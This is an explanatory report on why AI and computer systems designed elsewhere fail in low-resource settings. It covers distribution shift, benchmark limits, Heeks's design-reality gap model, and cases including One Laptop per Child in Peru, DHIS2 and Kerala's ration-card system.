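# Why AI models built elsewhere misbehave in low-resource settings

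## What counts as a model built elsewhere, and as misbehaviour?

Most widely used AI models come from companies and universities in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China, but people almost everywhere now use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI has spread faster than many earlier technologies in some places, though unevenly across countries and regions. In poorer countries, hospitals use software that reads X-rays, and charities use language models to build helplines for pregnant women, advice services for farmers and maths tutors. *Cutting through the Noise*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, reports more than 450 AI applications for health or education in low- and middle-income countries. Some of these systems do what their makers hoped, but others make more mistakes than they did in testing, sit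 unused, or run smoothly without improving anybody's health or schooling.

### Models, data and test scores

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only a little from written rules. To build one that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, developers collect thousands of images that doctors have labelled as showing the disease or not, rather than writing down what the disease looks like. The program turns each image into numbers and runs them through a long calculation to produce a guess, such as 0.7 for "probably tuberculosis". The calculation contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which often start out random. A training procedure compares the guess with the doctors' label and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After enough rounds, the guesses mostly agree with the labels,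 and the developers freeze the parameters.

A language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns the same way from text. It first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and companies then train it further on examples of good answers.

A model made this way tends to do badly on whatever its examples seldom contained, often with no sign that anything is wrong. Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs*, cite an imaging model whose sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, fell by up to 33% in younger patients, probably because the training data included too few of them. They ask whether any such model will work everywhere and for everyone. A mismatch between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

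A model reaches a patient or a pupil through an application, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reserves the term "AI system" for a model placed in one. The distinction matters because thousands of systems can use the same model. A charity that wants a maternity helpline usually rents a model rather than training one, then writes a prompt (plain instructions about how to answer) or pays for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of specific examples). Abrol, Chia and colleagues add in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* that most commercial models change constantly and can give different answers to the same question, so a test result from March may not describe the helpline in July.

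Developers usually judge a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or recordings. A score of 90% shows only that this version of the model gave the expected answer to nine in ten of these items in this format. Scores are useful because most benchmarks are public, so anyone can repeat the test and rank models by it. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report the score as though it were the ability itself. Inferring the ability from the score requires separate evidence.

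That evidence is often thin. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

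Averages can also hide poor performance in a particular place. Suppose a speech recogniser correctly transcribes 96% of 950 recordings from London and 40% of 50 recordings from Lagos. Its overall score is 93.2%, which is correct but no use to a clinic in Lagos.

Most languages have no benchmark score. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, an index of digital resources for 8,168 languages, found only 210 of them in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks they counted. One model in the index is listed as covering 1,849 languages. A language on such a list appeared in the training data, but the list doesn't show how much of it there was or how well the model handles it.

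### Two meanings of "low-resource"

Researchers apply "low-resource" to both languages and places. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. A low-resource setting is a place that is short of money, staff, equipment, electricity or connectivity.

In practice, researchers call languages "low-resource" more loosely than that definition allows. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found "low-resource" or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 such papers and found four ideas mixed together: political and economic standing; people and devices; artefacts such as software, data and descriptions of the language; and how much say speakers have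 in what others build for them. Lack of data was the most common criterion, and this report keeps to it because it bears most directly on how a model performs.

A language can have many speakers and still have little data. More than 121 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, which places it among the twenty most spoken languages in the world, yet existing text and speech collections represent it poorly, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech-translation benchmark for Nigerian languages. Languages with more speakers do tend to have more resources, and Massoud and Ahmadi report a correlation of 0.46 between a language's number of speakers and its resource score, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree exactly. But Basque and Welsh score far above what their size would suggest, because institutions and communities have put work into them. Within Africa, *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025)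 finds a similarly weak link between numbers of speakers and research papers, and attributes the attention Amharic receives to institutional support, access to data and language policy.

Language policy also explains how a poor clinic can work in a language with plenty of digital text. After independence Kenya kept much of Britain's approach, with English as the official language of formal sectors, so most of the country's digital and public text is in English or Kiswahili, according to Nigatu and colleagues. A Kenyan clinic may well keep its notes in English, the language that models handle best, and still struggle because its laptop loses power most afternoons. Marey and colleagues list similar problems: connections too weak for software that runs on distant servers, few people to repair equipment, and in Tanzania 60 radiologists for more than 58 million people.

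A low-resource setting doesn't have to be in a poor country either. *Unravelling 'low-resource settings'*, by van Zyl, Badenhorst and colleagues, examined 48 articles on rehabilitation, the care that helps people regain function after illness or injury, that all described their setting as low-resource. Eight of the studies took place in a high-income country, including diabetes programmes run entirely within the US health system. The shortages in the 48 articles fell under nine themes, including money, buildings, geography, social support and local beliefs. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *User-centered design and related participatory approaches in digital health innovations*, a plan for a review of digital health tools, includes a study from a deprived area of a rich country only if it presents its tool as a response to scarce resources or barriers to care, so being rural or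 poor is not enough.

The two shortages often occur together, as when a nurse with one shared phone treats patients who speak Pidgin, but they need separate remedies. Recording more speech can help a model trained on very little Pidgin, but a clinic with unreliable power needs something like a solar panel.

### Who made the choices

A model counts as built elsewhere when people outside the place of use chose its data, its tests, the hardware it needs and the goals it serves. For the maternity helpline, outsiders chose the texts that trained the underlying model, and if most of those describe American clinics, its advice will tend to suit that kind of clinic. They wrote the sample questions and the ideal answers, perhaps without knowing how women in the district describe blurred vision. They assumed that users would have a smartphone and a steady signal. They also chose a goal, such as passing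 urgent cases to a nurse, that can only be met if a nurse is on duty.

Who chose the data matters more than where it came from. Marey and colleagues use the phrase "AI colonialism" for a pattern in which communities supply data and get little of the value. But communities can also influence which data is used. In one speech project that Nigatu and colleagues describe, researchers recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha, an Indigenous language of North America also known as Mohawk. Community members told them that it would be wrong to use the voices of speakers who had died. The finished collection came to 3.46 hours, though an engineer looking only at accuracy would have kept all 24.

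A model can count as built elsewhere even in the country where it was made. *NaijaS2ST* includes Hausa, which more than 94 million people speak across West and Central Africa, but all of its Hausa recordings come from the city of Kano, in the dominant Kano dialect. That is reasonable for a first benchmark. Still, if Nigerian engineers tuned and tested a speech system on those recordings, then took it to a village with another dialect and no reliable signal, its data, tests and hardware would all be foreign there.

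Imported software can also become partly local. At University College Hospital in Ibadan, Nigeria, the charity RAD-AID set up an archive for medical images and AI software for chest X-rays. Marey and colleagues report that the software had been validated locally (checked for accuracy on local cases) and that the installation followed the hospital's existing way of working. So "built elsewhere" is a matter of degree, because a project can move one of the four choices closer to the users without moving the others.

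### Three kinds of misbehaviour

In this report, "misbehaviour" covers three kinds of failure: the output is wrong, the output is right but people cannot use the system, or people use the system as intended and are no better off. These are more mundane than what the word often suggests in AI research, such as deception or a system pursuing its own aims.

Abrol and colleagues give an example that can go wrong in each of these ways. A pregnant woman writes to a helpline that she has a headache, has been vomiting and cannot see properly. These are danger signs, and the system should transfer her to a nurse at once. If it tells her that headaches are common in early pregnancy, the output is wrong. If it gives the right answer but she cannot read the language, the signal drops, or nobody answers the transferred call, the system is unusable. If she reads the answer and speaks to the nurse, but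 the nearest hospital is four hours away and she has no transport, she is no better off even though every part of the helpline worked.

Each kind of misbehaviour needs its own evidence. To find wrong outputs, evaluators compare the system's answers with reference answers from experts. To find out whether people can use the system, they need to check usage records and watch people using it. To find out whether anyone is better off, they need a comparison group, ideally randomly assigned, because some of the women would have gone to hospital anyway.

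The scheme is close to one that development organisations already use. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which 30 experts helped to prepare, has four levels. The model level covers whether the system performs as intended, the product level whether it engages and keeps users, the user level whether it changes what they think, feel and do, and the impact level whether it improves outcomes such as learning, illness or income. Wrong output belongs to the model level, and lack of benefit belongs to the user and impact levels. Unusable systems fit least well, because the product level mostly concerns uptake. A tool that bores its users and a tool that a clinic cannot plug in would both show low use, for different reasons. *Bringing implementation science to AI*, by IDinsight, a research organisation that works on development programmes, fits unusable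 systems better because it describes the product level as a check on whether users can access, understand and interact with the tool.

Funders pay for these systems because they expect better health or more learning, so a system that delivers neither has failed, even if it is correct and well used. The model itself may not have misbehaved, since the fault may lie with the roads or the hospital. A system that makes mistakes can still leave people better off if what they had before was worse. The playbook tells evaluators to ask what the alternative is, which may be a human teacher, a simpler chatbot or a paper form.

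Most of the studies of languages, clinics, schools, farms and businesses in the following sections can provide evidence on only one or two of these three kinds. A speech benchmark, for example, can detect only wrong transcripts. A trial that finds no health gain may not show whether the advice was wrong, the staff ignored it, or the pharmacy had no drugs.

### Earlier computer projects in poorer countries

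Information and communication technology for development (ICT4D) is the practice and study of using computers and phones in poorer countries, based on the belief that they can reduce poverty, help economies grow and strengthen democracy. *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects* (Nzuza and Siebörger, 2025) cites research finding that ICT4D projects have missed their stated goals more often than they have met them, and that the failure rate has changed little over time. In the paper's own review of 20 articles, poor understanding of the local context stands out among the causes of failure because it makes the other problems worse, though good understanding does not guarantee success. The review is small and covers only economic development projects, leaving out health and education, which many AI projects now target. *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information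 Systems Projects in Developing Countries* (Heeks) makes the broader claim that most information systems in these countries fail totally or partially, and attributes this to the "design-reality gap", the mismatch between a system's design and the reality of its users.

This record is relevant to AI because the arrangement is similar. People in one place design a system, often with a donor's money, and people in another place have to live with its assumptions. The record also shows that a project can fail even when its software computes correctly. AI also makes wrong assumptions harder to notice. With an ordinary program, the user often runs into them, as when a form requires a postcode in a village that has none. A language model with a gap in its training data will usually produce a fluent answer anyway.

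## What is a design-reality gap?

A design-reality gap is the mismatch between a system's design and the conditions where people use it. In Heeks's model, which covers successes as well as failures, a larger gap means a higher risk of failure. *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999) developed the model using health systems, including some in rich countries, and called the mismatch a "conception-reality gap". Heeks's 2002 journal article on developing countries calls it a "design-actuality gap", and *eGovernment in Africa* (Heeks, 2003) applied the same model to government computer projects.

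### Why Heeks rejected a single recipe

Much of the earlier research on computer projects prescribed how to run them. Most studies of health systems ended with a list of good management practices, but hospitals kept running into trouble despite these lists. Research on developing countries tended to list obstacles, seldom with advice on how a project manager could overcome them. A few theorists had analysed single cases in depth, but in terms that people running projects found hard to use.

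Heeks began from contingency theory, an older idea in the study of organisations, which holds that no one way of organising is best and that what works depends on the situation. On this view, the same software can succeed in one hospital and fail in the next. Heeks contributed a way to examine, piece by piece, how well a particular system fits a particular place.

### Assumptions built into technology

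Some of a system's requirements are obvious, such as a power supply. Others are assumptions about users and their world that designers build in, often without noticing. Heeks calls these assumptions "inscriptions," a term from the sociology of technology.

A customs system in Ghana shows how design-reality gaps can matter. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body in Geneva, developed it with some help from Ghanaians who had studied in the West. According to a study that Heeks draws on, the developers assumed a Western culture of compliance and rationality. The system automated some procedures, but only a tiny minority of customs departments used it, most staff disliked it, and tax evasion and fraud continued.

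The inscriptions come from whichever group has the most say over the design, typically technical, managerial or clinical staff. These people needn't be foreign. Heeks describes the West as a state of mind as well as a place, and says African officials can acquire that state of mind through their education and bring it to systems designed at home.

### The seven dimensions

The model compares current conditions in a place with those the design would need or create there. Current conditions include people's beliefs and wants as well as their equipment. Heeks and colleagues split the comparison into seven dimensions, whose initials form the name ITPOSMO, and illustrate them with two cases. In one, an American scheme called ComputerLink connected 26 people with AIDS from their homes to each other and to an electronic encyclopaedia. In the other, a British hospital piloted and then abandoned an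 expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's decisions) for coloscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

| Dimension | ComputerLink (small gaps) | Coloscopy system (large gaps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Patients could look things up or ask each other by email | It produced statistics that few people wanted |
| Technology | Basic PCs, simple software, existing network links | It needed far more powerful equipment than the hospital had |
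| Processes | Patients went on seeking information and company much as before | It automated many decisions that staff had made themselves |
| Objectives and values | Patients said they valued the contact and the information | Medical staff feared automation, and senior managers had other priorities |
| Staffing and skills | One project nurse, some of the time, and few new skills | Staff found it hard to use |
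| Management systems and structures | It fitted the existing health service, with the nurse monitoring it | Little gap |
| Other resources (time and money) | US$350 of equipment per patient, available day and night | Slow and costly to run |

ComputerLink patients used the scheme an average of about 300 times each in six months and rated it well. That is good evidence that they could use it and wanted to, though it doesn't show that their health improved. The coloscopy system fit well on one dimension, but that was not enough to make up for the other six.

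Heeks and colleagues call the seven dimensions "necessary and sufficient" for understanding such gaps. That is a strong claim to base on a collection of case studies, and Heeks later posed it to students as an open question. The dimensions also overlap. In the coloscopy case, automating medical decisions counts as both a change of process and a clash of values.

### Rating the gap

An evaluator rates the gap on each of the seven dimensions as low, medium or high, and the ratings together give a rough idea of the risk. For e-government projects, Heeks later replaced these ratings with scores from 0 to 10, where 0 means the design would change nothing, 5 means some change, and 10 means complete and radical change. The total, out of 70, falls into one of five bands.

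| Total | Likely outcome if nobody acts to close the gaps |
| --- | --- |
| 0–14 | May well succeed |
| 15–28 | Might be a partial failure |
| 29–42 | Might fail totally, or might well be a partial failure |
| 43–56 | May well fail |
| 57–70 | Will almost certainly fail |

If an evaluator gave the coloscopy system 7 on six dimensions and 1 on management, the total would be 43, just inside the band for "may well fail", which matches what happened. But the total can also mislead. A records system might suit a clinic in every respect except that it needs mains electricity and the clinic has none. It could score 10 for technology and 0 for everything else, which would put it in the band for likely success even though the clinic couldn't use it. Equal weights also fit poorly with Heeks's view that objectives and values are the key dimension, through which culture and politics enter. So the total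 is probably most useful for starting a debate among the people running a project, and the seven separate scores are more informative.

In *Lessons Learned from an e-Government Implementation*, Lessa, Negash and Belachew (2012) applied the model to an Ethiopian government project they chose because it had succeeded. They found smaller gaps in processes and in management systems and structures than in the other five dimensions. These gaps are small or large only relative to others in the same project, so the finding doesn't contradict the model, but a project can evidently succeed even when it fits its setting better in some dimensions than in others.

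### What counts as failure

Heeks sorts projects by outcome. In a total failure, people either never put the system into use or abandon it at once. For instance, a municipal government in Southern Africa introduced a land-licensing system that nobody used, largely because powerful groups were making money from the old way of issuing licences.

In a partial failure, the system runs but misses major goals or has serious unwanted effects. In a sustainability failure, the system works at first but lapses after a year or so. For example, remote communities in South Africa's North-West Province welcomed touch-screen kiosks from the central government, but the content wasn't local or up to date, users could do little with it, and the kiosks were gone in less than a year. A project counts as a success if most of the groups involved reach their main goals without significant unwanted effects.

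A system can also be a replication failure, which means it works at its pilot site but cannot be repeated elsewhere. Heeks and colleagues suspect that such systems are common at health computing conferences. A zero-sum failure is a system that succeeds for one group and fails for another.

These definitions all depend on people's goals, so an evaluator can reach a different verdict depending on whom they ask. The groups profiting from land licences presumably didn't mind that the system went unused.

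### Why a zero gap is not the aim

A system that matched its surroundings exactly would change nothing, so there would be little reason to pay for it. Some gap is therefore deliberate. Heeks describes a trade-off in which a more ambitious design may bring larger benefits but carries a higher risk of failure.

The London Ambulance Service made a large, risky change when it replaced its way of dispatching ambulances with a new computerised system. The system collapsed within hours, and crews could not reach emergencies in time. An inquiry blamed the speed and depth of the change. By contrast, a British hospital deliberately kept changes to culture, work, information and finance small when it introduced a patient records system, and the system worked. A World Bank survey of government computer projects in Africa also found that ambitious or complex projects were the most likely to fail.

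Heeks thinks the trade-off is especially hard for African governments. Capital and skilled staff are scarce, so a failed project does them more harm, but only projects that change something can help them catch up with richer countries.

The model doesn't distinguish between the changes a system is meant to bring about and those that are side effects of its design. The coloscopy system was meant to automate medical decisions, but it also needed powerful computers because of how its designers built it. Both changes raise the score, so a project manager with a high score still has to work out whether to scale down the ambition or just find cheaper hardware.

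### Where large gaps come from

Heeks uses the term "archetypes" for typical situations that tend to produce large gaps. One is the *country-context gap*, which arises when one country uses a system designed for another. For example, governments often justify computers as a way to save on clerks. But average public-sector wages in Africa can be a tenth of Western ones or less, while computing can cost two to three times as much, so a design copied for its savings may replace cheap clerks with expensive machines. The two countries don't have to be a rich one and a poor one. Heeks (2003), in *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure*, warns that a system designed for New Delhi is unlikely to suit Johannesburg.

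In his 2002 article, Heeks gives the example of a field health information system in the Philippines. Its designers followed an American-style model and assumed there would be skilled programmers and project managers, sound equipment and networks, and health managers who wanted the kind of reports that an American health organisation uses. Heeks says none of this was in place, and the system failed.

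An earlier description of what appears to be the same system is more positive. According to *The Field Health Services Information System* (Sta. Maria, 1993), village health stations had previously prepared 71 different reports, and midwives had to spend three or four days a month shut away filling them in. The World Health Organization's Manila office outlined a replacement in 1987, the American aid agency USAID paid for its development, and it was in use nationwide by April 1990. Midwives kept paper lists of the patients due for care, and an operator in each provincial office typed their figures into a computer.

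Sta. Maria judges the system appropriate for its setting, but says it would have been better if the developers had taken more care over the computers. Programme managers also sent stand-ins to the workshops on what information people needed, then complained about the result once the system was being installed. USAID helped to publish this account, so it isn't neutral, and nationwide use doesn't prove that the system met its goals. Still, both verdicts may be partly right, since the paper lists seem to have suited the midwives better than the computers suited the offices above them.

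A *hard-soft gap* arises when designers treat an organisation as a logical machine for handling information, while the people in it work by politics, habit and personal trust. Heeks's example is a set of forestry projects in India that used geographical information systems, software that combines maps with other data about land, in this case from satellites. *Understanding IT and Social Transformation* (Barrett, Sahay and Walsham, 1996) reports on a three-year study of these projects with 150 interviews. Forest officers were used to judging a plantation by visiting it and talking to local staff. When planning where to plant, the head of a district typically relied on personal knowledge of the area rather than a land-use map. The software was useful only to people who thought about their work in terms of maps and trusted figures from scientists in distant institutes.

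Foresters were slow to adopt the maps, but the satellite data had a large effect on national government. The data showed that core forest shrank from about 14% of India's area in 1972 to 11% in 1982. Another project classed nearly a quarter of the country's land as degraded, which pushed the government to adopt new land policies. The gap was evidently much smaller for officials in the capital than for officers in the districts. Barrett and colleagues point out that travellers in India normally ask local people for directions instead of reading maps, so the case could equally count as a country-context gap.

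A fisheries ministry in East Africa is a clearer example. Its new system supplied formal scientific information for strategic decisions, but the decision makers ignored it. They relied on informal information and gut feeling, and personal and political interests strongly influenced their decisions.

Heeks's third archetype is the *private-public gap*, where a government office adopts software designed for companies. He admits that some of the contrasts behind the archetypes are stereotypes, such as the claim that African offices are more hierarchical than Western ones, and that many cases show the opposite. *The origins of failure* looks for the root causes of these gaps in a study of ration cards in the Indian state of Kerala.

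### How people narrow a gap

Gaps can change after a system arrives. Heeks uses the term local improvisation for the changes people make on the spot, either adapting the design to local conditions or altering those conditions to suit the design. He illustrates the first with a hospital in Guatemala and the second with firms in Sri Lanka. Altering conditions might mean training staff, buying a generator or rewriting a procedure.

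The design of the Philippine health system also changed when a 1991 law moved responsibility for health services from the national department to local governments, which gave the system different users. Because the midwives' lists were on paper and held the basic data, local offices could produce their own reports after small modifications, sometimes without a computer.

Online government services may need a larger change. Western designers usually expect citizens to have a computer or to use one somewhere like a library. Heeks, writing in 2003, expected most Africans to have neither option for some time, and proposed using intermediaries, such as community telecentre staff or accountants who file tax returns online.

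How much people can improvise depends partly on how deeply the system is inscribed. A word processor is shallowly inscribed. It needs a working computer and someone who can type, but a secretive ministry and an open one can both write letters on it. The forestry software is deeply inscribed because it makes sense only in an organisation that plans with maps and accepts measurements as grounds for decisions. Users can adapt a shallowly inscribed system to their own purposes, but with a deeply inscribed one they may have to change how they work or stop using it.

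It also helps to divide a project into parts. A modular design covers one function at a time, say payroll before stock control, and a stepwise design starts with a simple version of each function and adds to it. Each step then creates only a small gap, a mistake does less harm, and staff can correct the next step. Heeks's example is the Volta River Authority, Ghana's state power producer, where computerising the accounts and personnel work still had mixed results. Most managers in the finance department were pleased, but some lower-level staff were bitter about it, and older workers resisted most. Heeks classifies it as a zero-sum failure.

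The Johannesburg metropolitan council's intranet, an internal website for councillors and staff, went more smoothly. The developers used mainly equipment the council already had and built the site cheaply, in stages, without much pressure to finish. They had the skills they needed, the content was what users wanted, and senior politicians supported the project because it served their own ambitions. Council business became more open, and the project later included local community leaders. A project with a small design-reality gap can still change how an organisation works.

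Heeks and colleagues suggest going further by freezing one or more dimensions, for instance keeping every work procedure the same while the equipment changes. This lowers the risk but also limits what the project can achieve at that stage.

None of this happens unless somebody notices the mismatch. A programmer may not know that forest officers don't use maps, and a forest officer may not know which parts of the software are easy to change. Heeks therefore emphasizes the role of "hybrids", people who understand both the work and the technology. Consulting or involving users can supply some of the same knowledge, although he warns that participative techniques can fail too.

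## What do the ICT-for-development cases show?

If large gaps make failure likely, and systems designed elsewhere tend to have large gaps, many computer projects in poorer countries should have failed. Many do seem to have failed, but the figures are weak, and the better-documented cases fit the model less neatly than the short cases Heeks used to explain it.

### How often projects fail

In 2003 Heeks estimated that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were successes. Later works, including *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) and Silvia Masiero's *The origins of failure*, repeat these estimates.

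Masiero says the shares come from survey data. Most such surveys listed in Heeks's article on Africa from the same year are small sets of case studies. One covered eleven African e-government projects and found two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes. Another found that personnel systems in three African governments all missed their stated objectives. A third, of projects funded by the World Bank, found that almost all had partially failed, often because they lapsed. An older figure from Heeks was openly a "guesstimate". Heeks (1998), the report of a 1998 workshop in *Information Technology, Government and Development*, gives the failure rate of government systems as "up to 80%" in one place and "quite possibly at least 80%" in another.

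Heeks acknowledges that the evidence is not strong. Even aid donors, who should evaluate the projects they fund, rarely seemed to produce reports. The evidence therefore comes from case studies, and the projects that people wrote up may not resemble the rest. The samples are also very small. If 15% of projects succeed, a random sample of eleven would include no successes about one time in six. The eleven African projects are therefore compatible with Heeks's estimate, but they would fit a success rate of 5% even better.

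The person writing up a case also usually decides what counts as success. One of the African successes in Heeks's article is the computer system behind South Africa's 1999 elections, which helped to register 18.4 million voters in nine days. That account comes from Microsoft. It may well be accurate, but a software company is unlikely to publish an account of a project that went badly.

Most of these projects seem to have fallen short of their goals in some way. The exact split between total and partial failure is much less certain, and it may have changed since. Masiero, writing in 2016, had no newer figures but suspected that abandoned projects were becoming rarer as people grew used to phones and the internet. On this view, a more typical disappointment is now a system that people use but that doesn't deliver what they expected. Masiero calls this an "expectation failure", a term from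 earlier research on information systems.

### Laptops for schoolchildren in Peru

There is far better evidence on One Laptop per Child than on most projects in this field. In 2005, a team at the MIT Media Lab announced a $100 laptop for children in poor regions, but governments ended up paying about $200. The machine, called the XO, was sturdy and used little power. The foundation behind it wanted every child aged 6 to 12 to own one, and expected children to learn by exploring and working together. Peru took 902,000 laptops, more than any other country. Each laptop cost nearly half of what Peru spent on a primary pupil in a year.

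Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, ran the first large randomised evaluation. They took a government list of public schools in poor rural districts, grouped the schools by region, size and share of over-age pupils, and randomly chose about two-thirds of each group to receive a laptop for every pupil and teacher. About 15 months after the programme began, they collected data in 319 schools, 209 with the programme and 110 without. For logistical reasons they left out schools that didn't teach in Spanish, so the trial doesn't show how children taught in Quechua or another Indigenous language would have fared.

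The laptops arrived, and children used them. Programme schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the other schools. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils in programme schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the other schools. For computer use at home, the figures were 42% and 4%.

Pupils given laptops learned no more maths or Spanish than pupils without them. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.003 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread), with a standard error of 0.055. A true gain of more than about 0.11 is therefore unlikely, and even that would move a pupil only from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. Pupils with laptops did somewhat better on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed, by about five months of normal progress, but this result could easily be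 chance. *Technology and child development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the trial, calls the evidence on these skills inconclusive.

Cristia and colleagues also looked for where the programme stopped having an effect. Pupils with laptops attended school and did homework about as much as other pupils. The laptops came with about 200 e-books, in communities where only about a quarter of children had more than five books at home, but there was no sign that children read more. Usage logs showed a lot of word processing, games, music and sound or video recording. The government had installed 39 applications, none directly linked to the maths or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on which to use in which lesson. Hardly any of the schools had internet access, because the government had dropped that requirement to reach the poorest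 areas. Some head teachers locked the laptops up at school because the ministry wouldn't replace broken ones, and some parents preferred this because they feared having to pay for damage.

Perhaps 15 months was too short for teachers to learn how to use the laptops. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues tested this in *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025) by following schools and pupils until 2019. They used 531 other schools from the same initial pool, because the government had promised laptops to the first trial's comparison schools once that trial ended. Their 2024 draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run*, reports 296 schools with the programme and 235 without.

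The results hardly changed over ten years. A later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), rules out gains of more than 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade test scores. The programme had no effect on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school or enrolled at university. It lowered the share of pupils moving up a grade each year by one percentage point. The share finishing primary school on time was about two points lower, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some comparison schools also received XO laptops from 2011, which would shrink any measured difference, but the results hold for the earlier years, when the gap in laptop access was larger.

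A 2013 survey of 140 of these schools suggests that the problem lay in the classroom. Teachers in programme schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have received training, which was supposed to last 40 hours, but their digital skills were no better and they used computers in lessons only slightly more. Pupils became much better at using the XO, slightly better with ordinary computers and no better with the internet. *Home Computers and Child Outcomes* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2013) reports the same pattern in a separate trial in Peru, where children with an XO were far better at using it but no better with a Windows computer.

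In Heeks's terms, the designers had worked hard on the technology dimension, and the laptop suited rural schools fairly well, but the gaps in processes and skills were large. The design relied on children directing their own learning, or on teachers reorganising lessons around the laptop, and neither happened much. This explanation is convincing, but it is easy to give once the results are known.

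### Health statistics software from South Africa

The software now called DHIS2 collects figures from clinics, such as the number of children vaccinated in a month, and adds them up for districts and ministries. It began in South Africa after apartheid ended in 1994. The old government had run separate health services for different racial groups and areas, and their forms and statistics didn't match.

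South African health activists and researchers joined computer scientists from the University of Oslo to work with clinics in a few pilot districts around Cape Town. They first helped the districts agree on a short list of figures that every clinic would report. Then they built a free database on top of ordinary office software and changed it repeatedly as health workers tried it out. Each level of the health service could collect extra figures for its own use, as long as it supplied the shared ones. South Africa adopted the system nationally around 2000. Teams in other countries, including Mozambique and India, then adapted it, and a web-based version, DHIS2, followed in the mid-2000s. Health ministries in more than 70 countries now use DHIS2.

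A survey by Jørn Braa and Calle Hedberg, two of the people behind the new software, found widespread partial failure of high-cost systems in the same health service and little use of the data. Heeks includes it in his list of surveys. Their own system was cheap, started small and grew in steps, which is roughly what Heeks recommends. It is also shallowly inscribed in some respects, because the staff of a ministry that installs DHIS2 define the clinics, forms and indicators themselves. But the design still assumes that clinics report numbers upwards at regular intervals and that staff have time to do the counting.

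DHIS2 is the strongest case here for local adaptation, but unlike the evidence from Peru, the evidence for it doesn't come from random assignment. Foreign donors have paid for much of its spread, so the number of countries using it partly reflects that funding, and people involved in building it wrote much of the research about it. Long use in many countries is good evidence that health services can run the software and want to keep it, but much weaker evidence that it improves district managers' decisions or patients' health.

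### Ration cards in Kerala

India's Public Distribution System sells rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene to poor households at heavily subsidised prices. A household needs a ration card to buy them, and must replace it when the household moves, when a member joins or leaves, or when the shopkeeper's stamps have filled the pages. In the southern state of Kerala, people handed in a paper form at a local supply office, which sent it to a single Rationing Inspector's office in the state capital. By August 2010 an estimated 600,000 applications were backlogged.

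The next month the state launched the Ration Card Management System, which let people apply for ration cards online, usually at an Akshaya centre, one of the government's computer kiosks. Masiero conducted 126 interviews in Kerala in 2011 and 2012 with officials, designers and people who relied on the rations. By the usual measures the project had gone well. The software worked, the online procedure had almost entirely replaced paper, and kiosk staff said ration cards were among the services people requested most.

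Applicants were still disappointed. Applying took less time than queueing at the supply office, but the cards arrived late, often after the date printed on the receipt. The designers had computerised the application but did very little about the inspector's office, where a small staff handled the whole state's applications. When Masiero visited, the staff had received no computer training and barely knew the software. The state later began to replace the system with biometric identification. Masiero had no official figures on waiting times, so the interviews show widespread frustration but not how much the delays changed.

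Masiero classes the problem as a gap in objectives and values, because people wanted their cards faster and the design did little to help. But the case fits the model less well than that suggests. Kerala's system disappointed because it changed almost nothing in the inspector's office, the one place that needed to change. An evaluator who rated that office on processes or skills would therefore have found a small gap and predicted a low risk.

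### Objections to the model

Anyone who already knows that a project failed can find a gap to blame. Before the Peruvian trial, one evaluator might have given the laptops a low gap score because they were cheap, sturdy and preloaded with books, while another might have given them a high one because teachers had never taught with laptops. Successes are just as easy to explain afterwards. South Africa's election system apparently worked, even though it needed a nationwide satellite network and a barcode system for registering voters, which looks like a large gap. A defender of the model could reply that the organisers closed the gap by training 300,000 people.

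Heeks answers that project staff can rate the gaps before or during a project. *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, the paper with the 35, 50 and 15% estimate, ends with a real project that used the method to reduce its risks. This suggests that people can use the method, but one project can't show that the ratings forecast results. A better test would have people rate several dozen projects before launch and then compare the ratings with what happened. The ratings would also have to be more accurate than predicting failure every time, which would be right 85% of the time if Heeks's shares are correct.

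Another objection is that a project may have more than one "design" and more than one "reality", because the groups involved have different interests. Heeks raises this in a study question attached to the same paper. In Peru, the foundation wanted children to own their laptops, while some parents did not want the financial risk. In Kerala, the kiosks suited applicants and politicians, but the inspector's staff had little reason to welcome them. An evaluator can respond by rating the gap separately for each group. Four groups and seven dimensions would give 28 ratings, and adding them into one total would hide the conflicts between groups.

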